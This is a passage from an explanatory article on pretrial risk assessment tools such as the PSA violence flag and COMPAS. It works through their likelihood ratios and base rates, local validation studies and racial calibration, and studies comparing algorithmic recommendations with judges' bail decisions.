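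Defenders of detention can reasonably argue that a low probability of violence can still justify jailing someone. People often take burdensome precautions against unlikely disasters, and an 11% chance of murder would alarm almost anyone. On this view, the decision should depend on the probability multiplied by the harm. But severity can also weaken the case for detention. The PSA's violent outcome includes misdemeanour assault, and an 11% chance of an arrest for a shove is a poor reason to jail someone for months.

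The flag may also justify measures that burden the person much less than jail. A judge could order a flagged person to stay away from the alleged victim, or to check in weekly, even if the risk is too low to justify detention. Pollanen's conclusions allow such uses. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* suggests that courts might reasonably use tools to release more people automatically, but should not detain anyone automatically without a timely individual hearing. However, Mayson observed in 2018 that researchers knew almost nothing about how much measures short of detention reduce serious violence before trial.

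How courts use the flag therefore matters. Moore and colleagues report that the PSA's supporters first presented it as useful for both release and detention decisions but now say it should not be used to recommend detention. Many jurisdictions still treat the highest scores as a recommendation to detain.

### The same limit on judges

The precision bound also applies to human judgment. At a 3% base rate, a judge's instinct or a legislature's detention rule needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right in half the cases it flags. In Bernalillo County, 4% of released defendants originally charged with a violent felony had a new violent felony charge, compared with 3% of all released defendants. The rate was also 4% among the 1,411 people whom prosecutors had tried to detain but judges had released. These figures exclude the defendants judges agreed to detain, so they do not measure how well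 prosecutors choose their strongest cases.

This was the basis of one reply to the critics in 2019. In *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, Garrett, Rudin and Sarah Desmarais answered a New York Times article that made much the same case as the letter. They argued that calling the tools fundamentally flawed implies keeping the existing system, according to The ALI Adviser's *Law360 Article Argues in Favor of Risk Assessment Tools*. The reply is fair against anyone who would replace the flag with a judge's unaided guess, but it doesn't address the position that courts should stop detaining people on predictions of violence altogether. The letter's signers had also asked for other reforms, not for the old system.

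Judges sometimes have evidence that a tool lacks. Moore and colleagues give the example of a defendant who has boasted that he will kill a witness. Suppose such threats are eight times as common among people who go on to commit violence as among those who do not. If the threat is independent of the flag, their likelihood ratios multiply. For a flagged person who has made such a threat, the combined ratio is 4 × 8, or 32, which raises the probability of violence from 11% to about 50%. The bound is therefore a stronger objection to detaining people on a score alone than to detaining them after a hearing that produces specific evidence.

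### What probability would justify detention

Mayson asks whether the state could detain an equally dangerous person who had not been accused of anything. She imagines a state that checks criminal records at its driver-licensing offices and jails every visitor with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would object, yet 16% was the re-arrest rate for defendants a Florida pretrial tool rated high-risk. She finds no clear constitutional, moral or practical reason to set a lower threshold for defendants than for anyone else, a position she calls the parity principle.

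The principle does not set a numerical threshold. Mayson proposes that only a "substantial" risk of serious violent crime within six months should justify heavy restrictions, but leaves open whether that means 5%, 30% or 60%. Judges who find a substantial risk should at least have to state the probability. She works through one example using published cost estimates. Detaining ten defendants costs about $403,000, including the harm to them, while an aggravated assault costs $119,812. Detention breaks even if it prevents 3.36 assaults, so each of the ten must have about a 34% chance of committing one. At the flag's 11%, the crime would have to be about three times as costly as an aggravated assault for detention to break even. The true threshold is probably higher, because the estimate of what freedom is worth to a defendant is based on how much people paid for bail, and many of them had little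 money.

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Stevenson and Mayson asked people to compare the harms of jail and crime directly, without using dollar values. Respondents imagined being both a prisoner and a victim, and said how much time in jail would be as bad as a particular crime. The median answers were one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery and a month for an aggravated assault. People who had experienced jail or crime gave similar answers.

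If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, then detention does more harm than it prevents unless it stops at least one such assault for every month of jail. Stevenson and Mayson cite a 2010 validation of COMPAS in which 2.5% of the highest-risk group had a violent re-arrest within a month. At that rate, preventing one violent offence would take forty month-long detentions, so jail would do about forty times as much harm as it prevented. The flag in the 10,000-person example gives a similar result, since 11% over a typical case of about four months is a little under 3% a month.

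Pollanen describes Mayson and Stevenson's threshold as substantially higher than 50%, but it depends on the length of detention. Their summary of the study in The Appeal, *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, explains that a 50% chance of a serious assault within two weeks might justify two weeks in jail, while a full month in jail would require near certainty of one assault in that month. A percentage without a time period therefore can't show whether detention is justified, and *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* reports that its authors knew of no statute or court that had tied a numerical risk to a defined period.

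An obvious weakness of the survey is that many people do not think an accused person's suffering should count as much as a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that this intuition is strong, but argue that it conflicts with the ban on punishment before conviction. Even if the detainee's suffering counted for half, and every violent arrest represented five actual assaults, jail would still do four times as much harm as it prevented.

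The calculation is different for the worst crimes, because nearly everyone would rather spend forty months in jail than be killed. But these crimes are also the hardest to predict. Of the 15,134 people released in Bernalillo County, 11 were later charged with a violent first-degree felony, or about one in 1,400.

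## What validation studies have found about violence prediction

A validation study tests a tool on past cases from the place where courts will use it. The PSA's points are based on cases from other places, none later than 2011, so they may not fit Atlanta or San Francisco. Four studies published since 2021 give enough detail to calculate how often the violence flag is right. In all four, the flag distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk people less well than the invented flag in the 10,000-person example.

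### How a local validation works

Researchers usually start with every booking at a jail and narrow the sample to people who could have been re-arrested. In *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment*, DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues (2023) began with 51,867 bookings from 2017 and 2018 in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta. They removed 10,517 that fell outside the PSA's purpose, such as juvenile cases and probation violations, and 7,446 with unusable records. They also removed 13,695 cases in which the person stayed in jail until the case ended, which left 20,209 released people. Fulton County was not yet using the PSA, so the researchers calculated the scores from old records.

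The follow-up runs from release to the end of the case, and its length varies widely. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reports a median of 50 days in the Albuquerque area. *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021) reports a median of 144 days. A city with slower courts will therefore record more re-arrests even if its residents behave no differently.

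Validation studies measure violence as a new arrest or charge for an offence on the local violent list, so their results depend on which records the researchers search. Before San Francisco adopted the PSA, Christopher Lowenkamp, one of its developers, tested it on the city's cases from 2010 to 2013 using only the city's records. He found violent re-arrest rates of 6% for flagged people and 2% for everyone else. Skog and Lacoe later used the scores staff had given and searched for new arrests anywhere in California. They found rates of 36% and 16%. The people released may also have changed, but the sixfold increase among flagged people is a good reason to check which records each study searched before comparing their violence rates.

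Poor records can also shrink a study. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) hoped to validate the PSA on 53,268 cases from six judicial districts in New Mexico, but ended up with 10,872 cases from two. At least 40% of the cases were missing jail release logs, and some of the existing logs were handwritten. When the researchers looked up cases by hand, they disagreed with the state's database about violent re-arrest 4.3% of the time, a large error rate given that only about 6% of the sample had a violent re-arrest. One table lists only 83% of the sample as released before trial, although the stated method was to keep only released people. If the rest were in jail throughout, the true re-arrest rates for released people are higher than the published ones.

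With the sample and labels ready, researchers calculate an AUC and then test for racial differences, usually with a logistic regression of this form:

log odds of re-arrest = a + b × score + c × race + d × (race × score)

Race is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If d is zero but c is not, people with the same score have different odds of re-arrest depending on their race, and the difference is the same size at every score. If d is not zero, an extra point raises the odds more for one group than for the other. A tool passes when chance could explain both c and d. Like any test on re-arrest, this one can miss an error that affects both old and new arrests, as happened with Ellis and Frank.

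The people who pay for validations often have a stake in the tool. Arnold Ventures, which created the PSA, supported the Fulton County study, and the researchers thank two people for their "insights, feedback, and direction" in the same sentence as the foundation. The New Mexico studies were written for the state courts' administrative office, which has been extending the PSA to more districts. Skog and Lacoe's institute receives general funding from Arnold Ventures, but they did not seek its support for this report and worked without its input. University of California grants paid part of the cost, according to the California Policy Lab. These funding ties don't make the counts wrong, and the New Mexico reports in particular include results their client would not have wanted. The ties matter more for how conclusions are worded, because researchers have more freedom there.

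### Results for the violence flag

The table gives the results for violence. The Fulton County report lists re-arrests by the six-point violence score, not by the flag, so for that county the table counts scores of 4 or more as flagged. The likelihood ratios and Fulton County's flag AUC are calculated from each study's rates and counts.

| Place | Cases | Violent re-arrest, all | Share flagged | Violent re-arrest if flagged (PPV) | Violent re-arrest if not flagged | Likelihood ratio | AUC of flag | AUC of six-point score |
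|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernalillo County, New Mexico | 22,387 felony cases, 2017–2023 | 4.8% | 16.9% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 1.9 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| New Mexico, two other districts | 10,872 felony cases, 2019–2024 | 5.7% | 12.8% | 12.7% | 4.7% | 2.4 | 0.58 | – |
| Fulton County, Georgia | 20,209 cases, 2017–2018 | 7.4% | 9.1% | 18.0% | 6.4% | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| San Francisco | 9,881 cases, 2016–2019 | 18% | 11.5% | 36% | 16% | 2.6 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
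| Kentucky | Study from 2018 | 1% | – | – | – | – | – | 0.66 |
| Los Angeles County | Study from 2021 | 9% | – | – | – | – | – | 0.67 |

In Bernalillo County, for example, the flag marked 31% of the cases with a violent re-arrest (about 329 of 1,072) and 16% of those without one (about 3,456 of 21,315), which gives the ratio of 1.9.

In these four studies, flagged people were between two and three times as likely as unflagged people to be arrested for violence. The likelihood ratios, from 1.9 to 2.7, are at the bottom of the 2 to 6 range that Pollanen gives for existing tools. At a 3% base rate, flags of this strength would be right about 6% to 8% of the time. The flag was right 36% of the time in San Francisco and 8.7% of the time in Bernalillo County, mostly because San Francisco's base rate was higher. The flag's AUC was 0.57 in both places.

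The six-point score predicts violent re-arrest better than the flag in every study that tested both, because the flag groups together people with different levels of risk. In Fulton County, 4% of people who scored 1 had a violent re-arrest, compared with 11% of those who scored 3 and 17% of those who scored 4. A judge who sees only the flag sees "no" both for people who scored 1 and for people who scored 3. Unflagged people accounted for 1,169 of the county's 1,501 violent re-arrests. An AUC of 0.65 or 0.66 quoted for the PSA's violence prediction normally refers to the score, which judges do not see.

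Severson and Ferguson also suggest that the flag's AUC is low because violence is rare, which leaves a model too few violent cases to learn from. This may apply to a model trained on local data, but the PSA's formula is fixed. Having few re-arrests makes the estimate of its AUC less certain but does not bias it downward.

The Kentucky and Los Angeles figures come from a comparison in the San Francisco report, which lists them beside its own six-point result. Severson and colleagues give a higher range for Kentucky, 0.67 to 0.70 across the PSA's outcomes. The San Francisco comparison also lists AUCs for violence of 0.68 in Lucas County, Ohio, 0.61 in McLean County, Illinois, and 0.55 in Harris County, Texas. Part of that spread may come from mixing two measures. *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* describes the violence output as an on-off flag, and the same team studied Harris County,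 so the two lowest AUCs could be for the flag.

Much of the violence covered by these labels is minor. In Bernalillo County, the most serious new charge was violent in 1,074 cases. That charge was a misdemeanour or petty misdemeanour in 403 of them and a first-degree felony in 18. With 18 such felony cases in six years, no study of one county could measure how well the flag predicts the worst violence.

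Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, has calculated the flag since June 2023 but leaves it out of the report that judges receive. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, explain that local officials wanted to avoid misinforming judges, and add that places using the PSA have consistently found the flag's scoring unreliable. "Unreliable" is too strong, since flagged people had double or nearly triple the violent re-arrest rate of other defendants. Their claim that the flag overclassifies people is easier to defend, because between 64% and 91% of flagged people in the four studies had no violent re-arrest.

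### What "fair" and "good" mean

Validation reports usually give an AUC a verbal rating. The ratings come from a 2013 guide to risk tools by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh, which researchers interpret differently.

| AUC | Bernalillo County report (2024) | New Mexico report (2025) | San Francisco report (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.55 to 0.63 | Fair | Poor | Fair, but not strong |
| About 0.64 to 0.70 | Good | Fair | Moderate |
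| Above about 0.71 | Excellent | Good to excellent | Strong |

The two New Mexico reports share two authors, but the first calls an AUC of 0.571 for the flag "fair" and the second calls a higher one, 0.584, poor. Skog and Lacoe describe the Harris County result as having no predictive value, although 0.55 is "fair" on their own scale.

The labels rank a tool against other tools in criminal justice, where AUCs between 0.6 and 0.7 are normal. They don't indicate how accurate a prediction should be before a court uses it to restrict someone's liberty. The AUC of 0.57 comes from pairing Bernalillo County cases that had a violent re-arrest with cases that did not. The flag marks only the case with the violent re-arrest in 26% of pairs, only the other case in 11%, and both or neither in the remaining 63%.

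### Black defendants in Bernalillo County

Severson and Ferguson calculated the flag's AUC and odds ratio separately for four groups. They gave each AUC a 99% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data.

| Group | Cases | AUC of flag (99% interval) | Odds ratio (99% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 10,170 | 0.556 (0.530–0.582) | 1.96 (1.49–2.54) |
| White | 7,169 | 0.585 (0.550–0.619) | 2.90 (2.05–4.04) |
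| Native American | 1,782 | 0.626 (0.561–0.692) | 3.01 (1.77–5.15) |
| Black | 1,690 | 0.530 (0.471–0.589) | 1.37 (0.76–2.37) |

Severson and Ferguson conclude that the flag predicted violence no better than chance for black defendants. For this group, the interval for the AUC includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing, and the interval for the odds ratio includes 1, which means no difference. An odds ratio of 1.37 would raise a 6% chance of violent re-arrest to about 8%.

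The data do not establish that conclusion, because the same interval also includes 0.585, the estimate for white defendants, and 0.571, the estimate for all defendants. The results are consistent with the flag being useless for black defendants, but also with it working as well for them as for the county as a whole. Severson and Ferguson acknowledge that the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

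The interval is wide because violent re-arrests are rare. Black defendants had the highest rate of the groups whose rates the report gives, 6.4%, but that is only about 108 cases, and this small number accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many black defendants, roughly 6,800, and the county had 1,690 in six years. The published interval is also a little too narrow, because the 22,387 cases involve 15,831 people, and cases involving the same person are not independent.

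Severson and Ferguson suggest two possible explanations. Something they did not measure may affect both race and re-arrest, or the flag may work differently for subgroups, such as black men and black women. They tested neither explanation and call for further research. Pollanen's model offers a third, because it predicts that the flag will be weaker for any group whose records heavy policing has inflated. The result could also be due to chance, which is hard to rule out with only 108 re-arrests.

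The full six-point score performed somewhat better than the flag. Its AUC for black defendants was 0.578, with an interval from 0.509 to 0.647, which excludes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Severson and Ferguson therefore suggest that courts consider showing judges the score instead of the flag.

Other studies in New Mexico have not settled the question. The 2025 study covers different districts, so it could have been an independent check, but its records lacked race for 64.6% of the sample. It identified 78 black defendants, about four of whom would have had a violent re-arrest at the sample's overall rate. That is too few for the test, and Severson and colleagues did not attempt it. A 2021 study of Bernalillo County found no significant differences by race in 10,289 cases, but most of those cases fall within the period of the 2024 study, so the two studies are not independent.

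### Race in San Francisco and Fulton County

San Francisco's sample provides a much better test because it includes 897 violent re-arrests of black defendants, about eight times as many as Bernalillo County's. The likelihood ratios in this table are calculated from the report's counts.

| | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,899 | 2,401 | 2,864 |
| Violent re-arrest if flagged | 36% | 38% | 36% |
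| Violent re-arrest if not flagged | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 4% | 8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| AUC of flag | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| AUC of six-point score | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The score ranked black defendants less accurately than white defendants, and the difference of 0.08 was statistically significant. A flag was also weaker evidence of violent re-arrest for black defendants, with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, compared with 3.0 for white defendants. The flag's PPV was similar for both groups only because black defendants had a higher base rate of violent re-arrest (23% compared with 15%). COMPAS showed the same pattern of similar PPVs and unequal false positive rates.

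Skog and Lacoe conclude that the flag is not calibrated by race. Their regression supports this, but they misdescribe the difference. Their figures show that 64% of flagged defendants in both groups avoided a violent arrest, yet they write that flagged black people were more likely to avoid one than flagged white people. The gap is among unflagged people, of whom 80% of black and 87% of white defendants avoided a violent arrest. The regression coefficient behind their claim, 0.07, is the difference between the drop associated with a flag for white defendants (23 percentage points, from 87% to 64%) and the drop for black defendants (16 points, from 80% to 64%).

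The flag does not overstate the chance that a flagged black person in San Francisco will be arrested for violence. It is worse at distinguishing black defendants who will be arrested for violence from those who won't, mainly because unflagged black defendants are arrested more often than unflagged white defendants. Re-arrest data cannot show whether unflagged black defendants also commit more violence. The result held when Skog and Lacoe adjusted for the type of supervision each person received after release. They found no significant difference between Latino and white defendants, or between men and women.

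DeMichele and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in Fulton County, reporting no evidence of predictive bias in the violence score. They compared white people with everyone else, whom they grouped as people of color, and tested d, the effect of race on what an extra point means. The odds ratio was 1.166 with a p-value of 0.051, so a difference at least this large would appear about 5% of the time by chance alone. They had set their significance threshold at 0.1%, so they did not count the difference as evidence of bias.

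In the version of the regression without d, however, white people's odds of a violent re-arrest were about a third lower than those of people of color with the same score (an odds ratio of 0.671). The difference was well past the threshold for statistical significance, but the report doesn't discuss it. Based on the full model's coefficients, the chance of a violent re-arrest at the lowest score was about 4.8% for people of color and 2.8% for white people. At a score of 4, it was about 17% and 15%.

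This is a failure of calibration by the standard that Skog and Lacoe applied, because people of color were re-arrested more often than white people with the same score. The usual complaint is the opposite, that scores are too high for people of color. DeMichele and colleagues were mainly looking for that problem, and their answer to that narrower question is right, at least if re-arrest is a sound outcome measure.

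A significance threshold of 0.1% reduces the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, but it also makes a test for bias more likely to find none. White people in Fulton County had only 152 violent re-arrests, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference in what a point on the score means for them. A finding of "no significant difference" in a study like this is therefore weak evidence that the score means the same thing for everyone.

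### Comparison with other tools

Four of the five items in the flag's formula add surprisingly little to the fifth, which is whether the current charge is violent. In San Francisco, 31% of people booked for a violent offence had a violent re-arrest, compared with 13% of everyone else. Used alone as a yes-or-no test, the current charge would have an AUC of about 0.62 there, compared with 0.57 for the flag. In Bernalillo County, the current charge's published correlation with violent re-arrest implies an AUC of about 0.57, the same as the flag's. The flag's one advantage in San Francisco is that it marks a smaller group with a higher rate of violent re-arrest. It marks 11.5% of people, 36% of whom have a violent re-arrest, while the current charge marks 28%, 31% of whom do.

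Northpointe found that a current violent offence does not help to predict later violence in general, but in San Francisco it helped more than any other factor in the flag. Northpointe aimed to predict over a longer period, and a violent charge may matter most in the weeks after an arrest, when a dispute is still going on.

The flag seems to make poor use of age. In Bernalillo County, the extra point for people under 21 with a violent charge had no significant correlation with violent re-arrest, and only 3% of cases qualified for it. Severson and Ferguson recommend studying the item further, then rescoring or dropping it if the results hold. Yet when Severson and colleagues used exact age in two machine-learning models for the other New Mexico districts, it was the most important predictor of violence in both. The models, random forests and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. Such methods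 tend to favour inputs with many possible values, like age in years, over yes-or-no items, so the ranking probably overstates the importance of age. Neither New Mexico study reports whether its models predicted violence more accurately than the flag.

Pollanen's likelihood ratio for the COMPAS violence score in Broward County was 4.3, compared with 1.9 to 2.7 for the flag. The difference could be due to the Broward data's longer follow-up and broader definition of violence, or to a different cut-off, rather than to COMPAS being a better predictor. As in San Francisco, the false positive rate was higher for black defendants than for white ones.

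A fair comparison of tools scores the same people with each one. Caroline Wang, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues did this with data from Florida and Kentucky. They compared the PSA and COMPAS with models trained on fuller criminal histories, using outcomes that included violent crime. Several of their models were simple enough to print as a short table of points, and these predicted about as well as complex machine learning and better than either existing tool. The researchers also concluded that models should be trained separately for each place and updated over time.

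That is a good argument for local formulas, but a model fitted to a single county's arrests also reflects how that county's police make arrests. It could therefore become better at predicting violent re-arrest while becoming worse at predicting violence itself, as happened with neighbourhood in the simulated population.

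## Comparing tools with judges

Validation studies count re-arrests among released people, which is enough to check whether higher scores go with more re-arrests. Comparing a tool with a judge is harder because, when the tool would have released someone the judge jailed, there is no record of what that person would have done if released.

### Outcomes that never happened

Statisticians call this the **selective labels** problem. Outcomes exist only for the people judges released, and judges do not choose those people at random.

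Suppose 1,000 people come before a court and the judges jail the 200 they consider most dangerous. Police later arrest 24 of the other 800, or 3%, for violence. The court's records can't show how many of the 200 would have been arrested for violence if released. If the judges chose well, it might be 40, and the rate for all 1,000 people would have been 6.4% had everyone been released. If the judges chose no better than chance, it would be about 6, and the overall rate would have been 3%.

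Now suppose a tool would have released 50 of those 200 people and jailed 50 others in their place. A researcher can use arrest records to count the arrests that jailing the second 50 would have prevented, but can't count the arrests that releasing the first 50 would have added, because they were in jail.

Jailed people might have behaved differently from released people with the same record, because judges see things that are not in the data. A judge may release a man whose employer came to court and jail another with an identical record who threatened a witness. The first man's good behavior is then weak evidence of how the second would have behaved if released.

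Without some assumption about what jailed people would have done if released, researchers can learn almost nothing about whether judges do better or worse than a risk tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city whose court uses such a tool. They first assumed that none of the jailed people would have missed court or been re-arrested, and then that all of them would have. Between those extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anything from 0% to 98%.

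### Strict and lenient judges

Many courts assign judges by rota, which is close to random, so researchers call it quasi-random assignment. Researchers used it to study detention and guilty pleas. It also helps with selective labels, because a lenient judge's records then contain outcomes for the kind of person a strict judge would have jailed.

Here are three invented judges with 1,000 similar cases each.

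| Judge | Released | Re-arrested | Re-arrest rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| Middling | 800 | 88 | 11% |
| Lenient | 900 | 108 | 12% |

The re-arrest rate rises by one point for every 100 extra releases. If that continues, releasing all 1,000 people would lead to 130 re-arrests, a rate of 13%. The strict judge's 700 releases account for 70 of those, so the 300 people in jail would have accounted for about 60. That is a rate of 20%, compared with 10% for the people released, so the strict judge did pick out riskier people to jail.

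The same data can be used to compare a tool with the strict judge. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 900 releases are all on record, so no one has to guess them. If the tool had been used to jail the 200 of those people with the highest scores, 700 would have been free, as many as the strict judge released. If those 200 people accounted for 50 of the 108 re-arrests, 58 would remain, compared with the strict judge's 70, so the tool would have done better.

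This comparison only tests the tool on people whom a lenient judge was willing to release. The first method covers everyone, but it assumes that the trend across judges continues beyond the most lenient one, and the trend might change there. If even the most lenient judge never releases people who have threatened to kill someone, no amount of data on other defendants will show what those people would do if released.

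### The New York City simulation

The best-known comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), uses 758,027 bail decisions on people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date.

The algorithm was far more complex than the PSA's points table. It combined many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before. Its inputs were the current charge, the person's age and their criminal record, including prior arrests, convictions and missed hearings. It did not use race, ethnicity or sex.

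New York law at the time required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The study's main outcome is therefore a missed hearing, which is labeled "crime" for short in the paper. The reported 24.7% reduction in crime is a reduction in missed hearings, though people often quote it as if it referred to robberies and assaults.

| Who decides | People jailed | Missed court, as a share of all cases |
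|---|---|---|
| Judges | 26% | 11.3% |
| Algorithm, jailing as many people | 26% | 8.5% |
| Algorithm, allowing as many missed hearings | 15% | 11.3% |

The last row shows a 41.9% cut in the number of people jailed. The gains are large because the judges often released people the algorithm rated as very risky, including nearly half of the riskiest 1%. More than half of those released from that group then missed court.

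Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm also reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. They checked this in case judges had been accepting more missed hearings in pursuit of another goal, such as preventing violence. The crime results depend on arrests, so label bias applies to them. It matters less for missed hearings, which the court records itself.

Black people made up 57% of those the judges jailed and 60% of those the unconstrained algorithm would have jailed. When required to release every racial group at the same rate, the algorithm still reduced missed hearings by about 23%. In this simulation, then, the requirement greatly reduced racial disparity with very little loss of accuracy.

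The figures in the table depend on the assumption that jailed people would have behaved like released people with similar records. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by comparing strict and lenient judges, and the algorithm again chose better than the strict judges did. A second assumption is harder to test because the simulation replaces the judge. The simulation has the algorithm decide every case, with nobody overruling it and defendants behaving as they did before, which is not how any American court works.

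### Mistakes that strictness cannot explain

Two judges who jail different people may simply disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The economist Ashesh Rambachan devised a test for mistakes that such a disagreement could not explain.

Suppose a judge releases most people in one group, and 30% of those released miss court. The judge evidently tolerates a risk of 30%. The same judge jails most people in a second group, whose risk is at most 15%, judging from lenient judges' records. The judge's overall strictness can't explain both decisions, because a judge strict enough to jail the second group would also have jailed the first. Unless there is a separate reason to treat the groups differently, the judge has misjudged the risk of at least one of them.

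Rambachan applied this test to the same New York City decisions. An early version of the paper, quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*, found that at least 32% of the judges made choices that no consistent weighing of accurately predicted risks could produce. The version published in 2024 lowered the figure to at least 20%. Both figures are minimums because a judge can make many mistakes without failing the test.

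In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull used the quasi-random assignment of cases to New York City judges to test an algorithm for racial discrimination. They extrapolated across judges, separately for black and white defendants, to estimate how many people in each group would have missed court or been re-arrested if everyone had been released. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the algorithm recommended release about 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for black defendants, although race was not among its inputs.

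They call this gap discrimination, but part of it could come from different base rates, as with a gap in error rates. The method is useful because it includes jailed people, whom ProPublica could not fully account for in its false positive rates for COMPAS.

### Judges who overrule a tool

The New York judges in these studies worked without the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges who have a tool's advice make better decisions than the tool when they disagree with it. Their data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020.

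The city had developed its own tool, whose inputs include the number of prior arrests and age at first arrest. It recommended jail only for people with the highest score for risk of a new arrest, who made up about 16% of cases. Judges gave the recommendations some weight, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff between the two. But they released 54% of the people for whom the tool recommended jail, and jailed 12% of those for whom it recommended release.

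A judge may overrule a tool just because he or she prefers to release more people. To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the results with those expected from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They estimated how detained defendants would have behaved if released by extrapolating the trend across strict and lenient judges.

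At equal release rates, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct (missed hearings or new arrests) than the tool's, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests, so the judges were not sacrificing accuracy on minor misconduct to better predict violence.

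The comparison with random choice is the least certain of these findings. Among released people, 15.9% had some misconduct, and the estimate for releasing everyone is 14.7%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people in jail would have missed court or been re-arrested. That would mean judges on average jailed the safer people, which is hard to believe, and the estimate is too imprecise to establish it. The 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the implied rate for jailed people could be anywhere between zero and about 20%. The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is more certain, and it held up when the researchers extended the line in other ways.

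The way hearings were run may also explain part of the result. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally took less than five minutes and almost never included the prosecutor. A judge who hears witnesses might have more information to add to a score, as in the earlier example of the defendant who threatened to kill someone.

Even in these conditions, about 10% of the judges did better than the tool. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for people with similar records, but they used facts outside the formula differently. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were less likely to be in the better group.

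After handling a case in which police had arrested a released defendant for serious violence, the weaker judges also jailed more low-risk people who had no connection to that defendant. A killing like the one in Charlotte could have the same effect on every magistrate who reads about it.

About a third of the judges produced smaller gaps than the tool would have between white and non-white people with the same potential for misconduct. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps, so accuracy and racial fairness did not conflict in this court.

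These comparisons measure how well judges and tools predict recorded outcomes, so label bias affects them too. A judge who discounts a string of minor arrests from a heavily policed street would score as less accurate, even if doing so improved the judge's predictions of actual crime.

Public pressure makes judges follow the tool more, at least for a while. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to accept a recommendation to jail a defendant just before the vote. Afterwards they went back to their usual habits, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

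### What happened in Kentucky and Texas

A tool can rank people better than judges do and still change very little, because judges decide what to do with the ranking. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argued that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them. *Man and Machine* (2026), a later review of the research, finds that the tools have changed judges' bail and sentencing choices only a little, if at all.

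Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson compared outcomes before and after the law, using more than a million criminal cases. Judges substantially changed the kinds of bail they set, but the share of people released rose only slightly. Missed hearings and new arrests also rose. After accounting for regional differences in trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial gaps in detention.

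More than half of the small initial increase in releases had disappeared by early 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Stevenson told the publication that "judges were going back to their prior ways". Judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores, and nobody checked how they used them.

A before-and-after comparison is weak because other things change as well, and it can't separate the effect of the score from that of the advice attached to it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* isolates the effect of the advice. According to the summary of its design in Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), Kentucky judges saw risk scores without recommendations before June 2011. From then on, they also received a recommendation of lenient bail, but only for people below a certain score.

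Two people just on either side of that cut-off have nearly the same risk, and judges had scores for both before and after the change. Only the person below the cut-off gained a recommendation. If judges became more lenient towards only that person, the recommendation is the likely cause, because the predictions did not change.

For cases near the cutoff, the tool's recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, even though they gave judges no new information about the defendants. Albright thinks recommendations reduce the blame judges face for mistakes, since a judge who follows the official advice and releases someone who then commits a crime can point to the advice.

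In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023) found that the recommendations also widened the gap in lenient bail between black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others.

A recommendation can create a racial gap in bail decisions even if no judge treats the races differently. In an invented example, one judge sees 90 white and 10 black defendants, and another sees 50 of each, all with the same risk score. Both judges grant lenient bail in 40% of cases. When a tool recommends lenient bail for these defendants, the first judge raises that rate to 60% and the second ignores the recommendation. Across the two courts, 53% of white defendants then get lenient bail, compared with 43% of black defendants. Some judges may also have treated people differently within their own courts. In a 2019 paper, Albright found that Kentucky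 judges were more likely to reject the lenient default for moderate-risk defendants who were black.

Stevenson's finding of no effect on racial gaps is compatible with Albright's finding. Stevenson looked at who stayed in jail, while Albright looked at the type of bail and compared people with the same risk score. Stevenson also adjusted for regional trends, which would remove some of the gap that arises when judges in different places respond differently to the tool.

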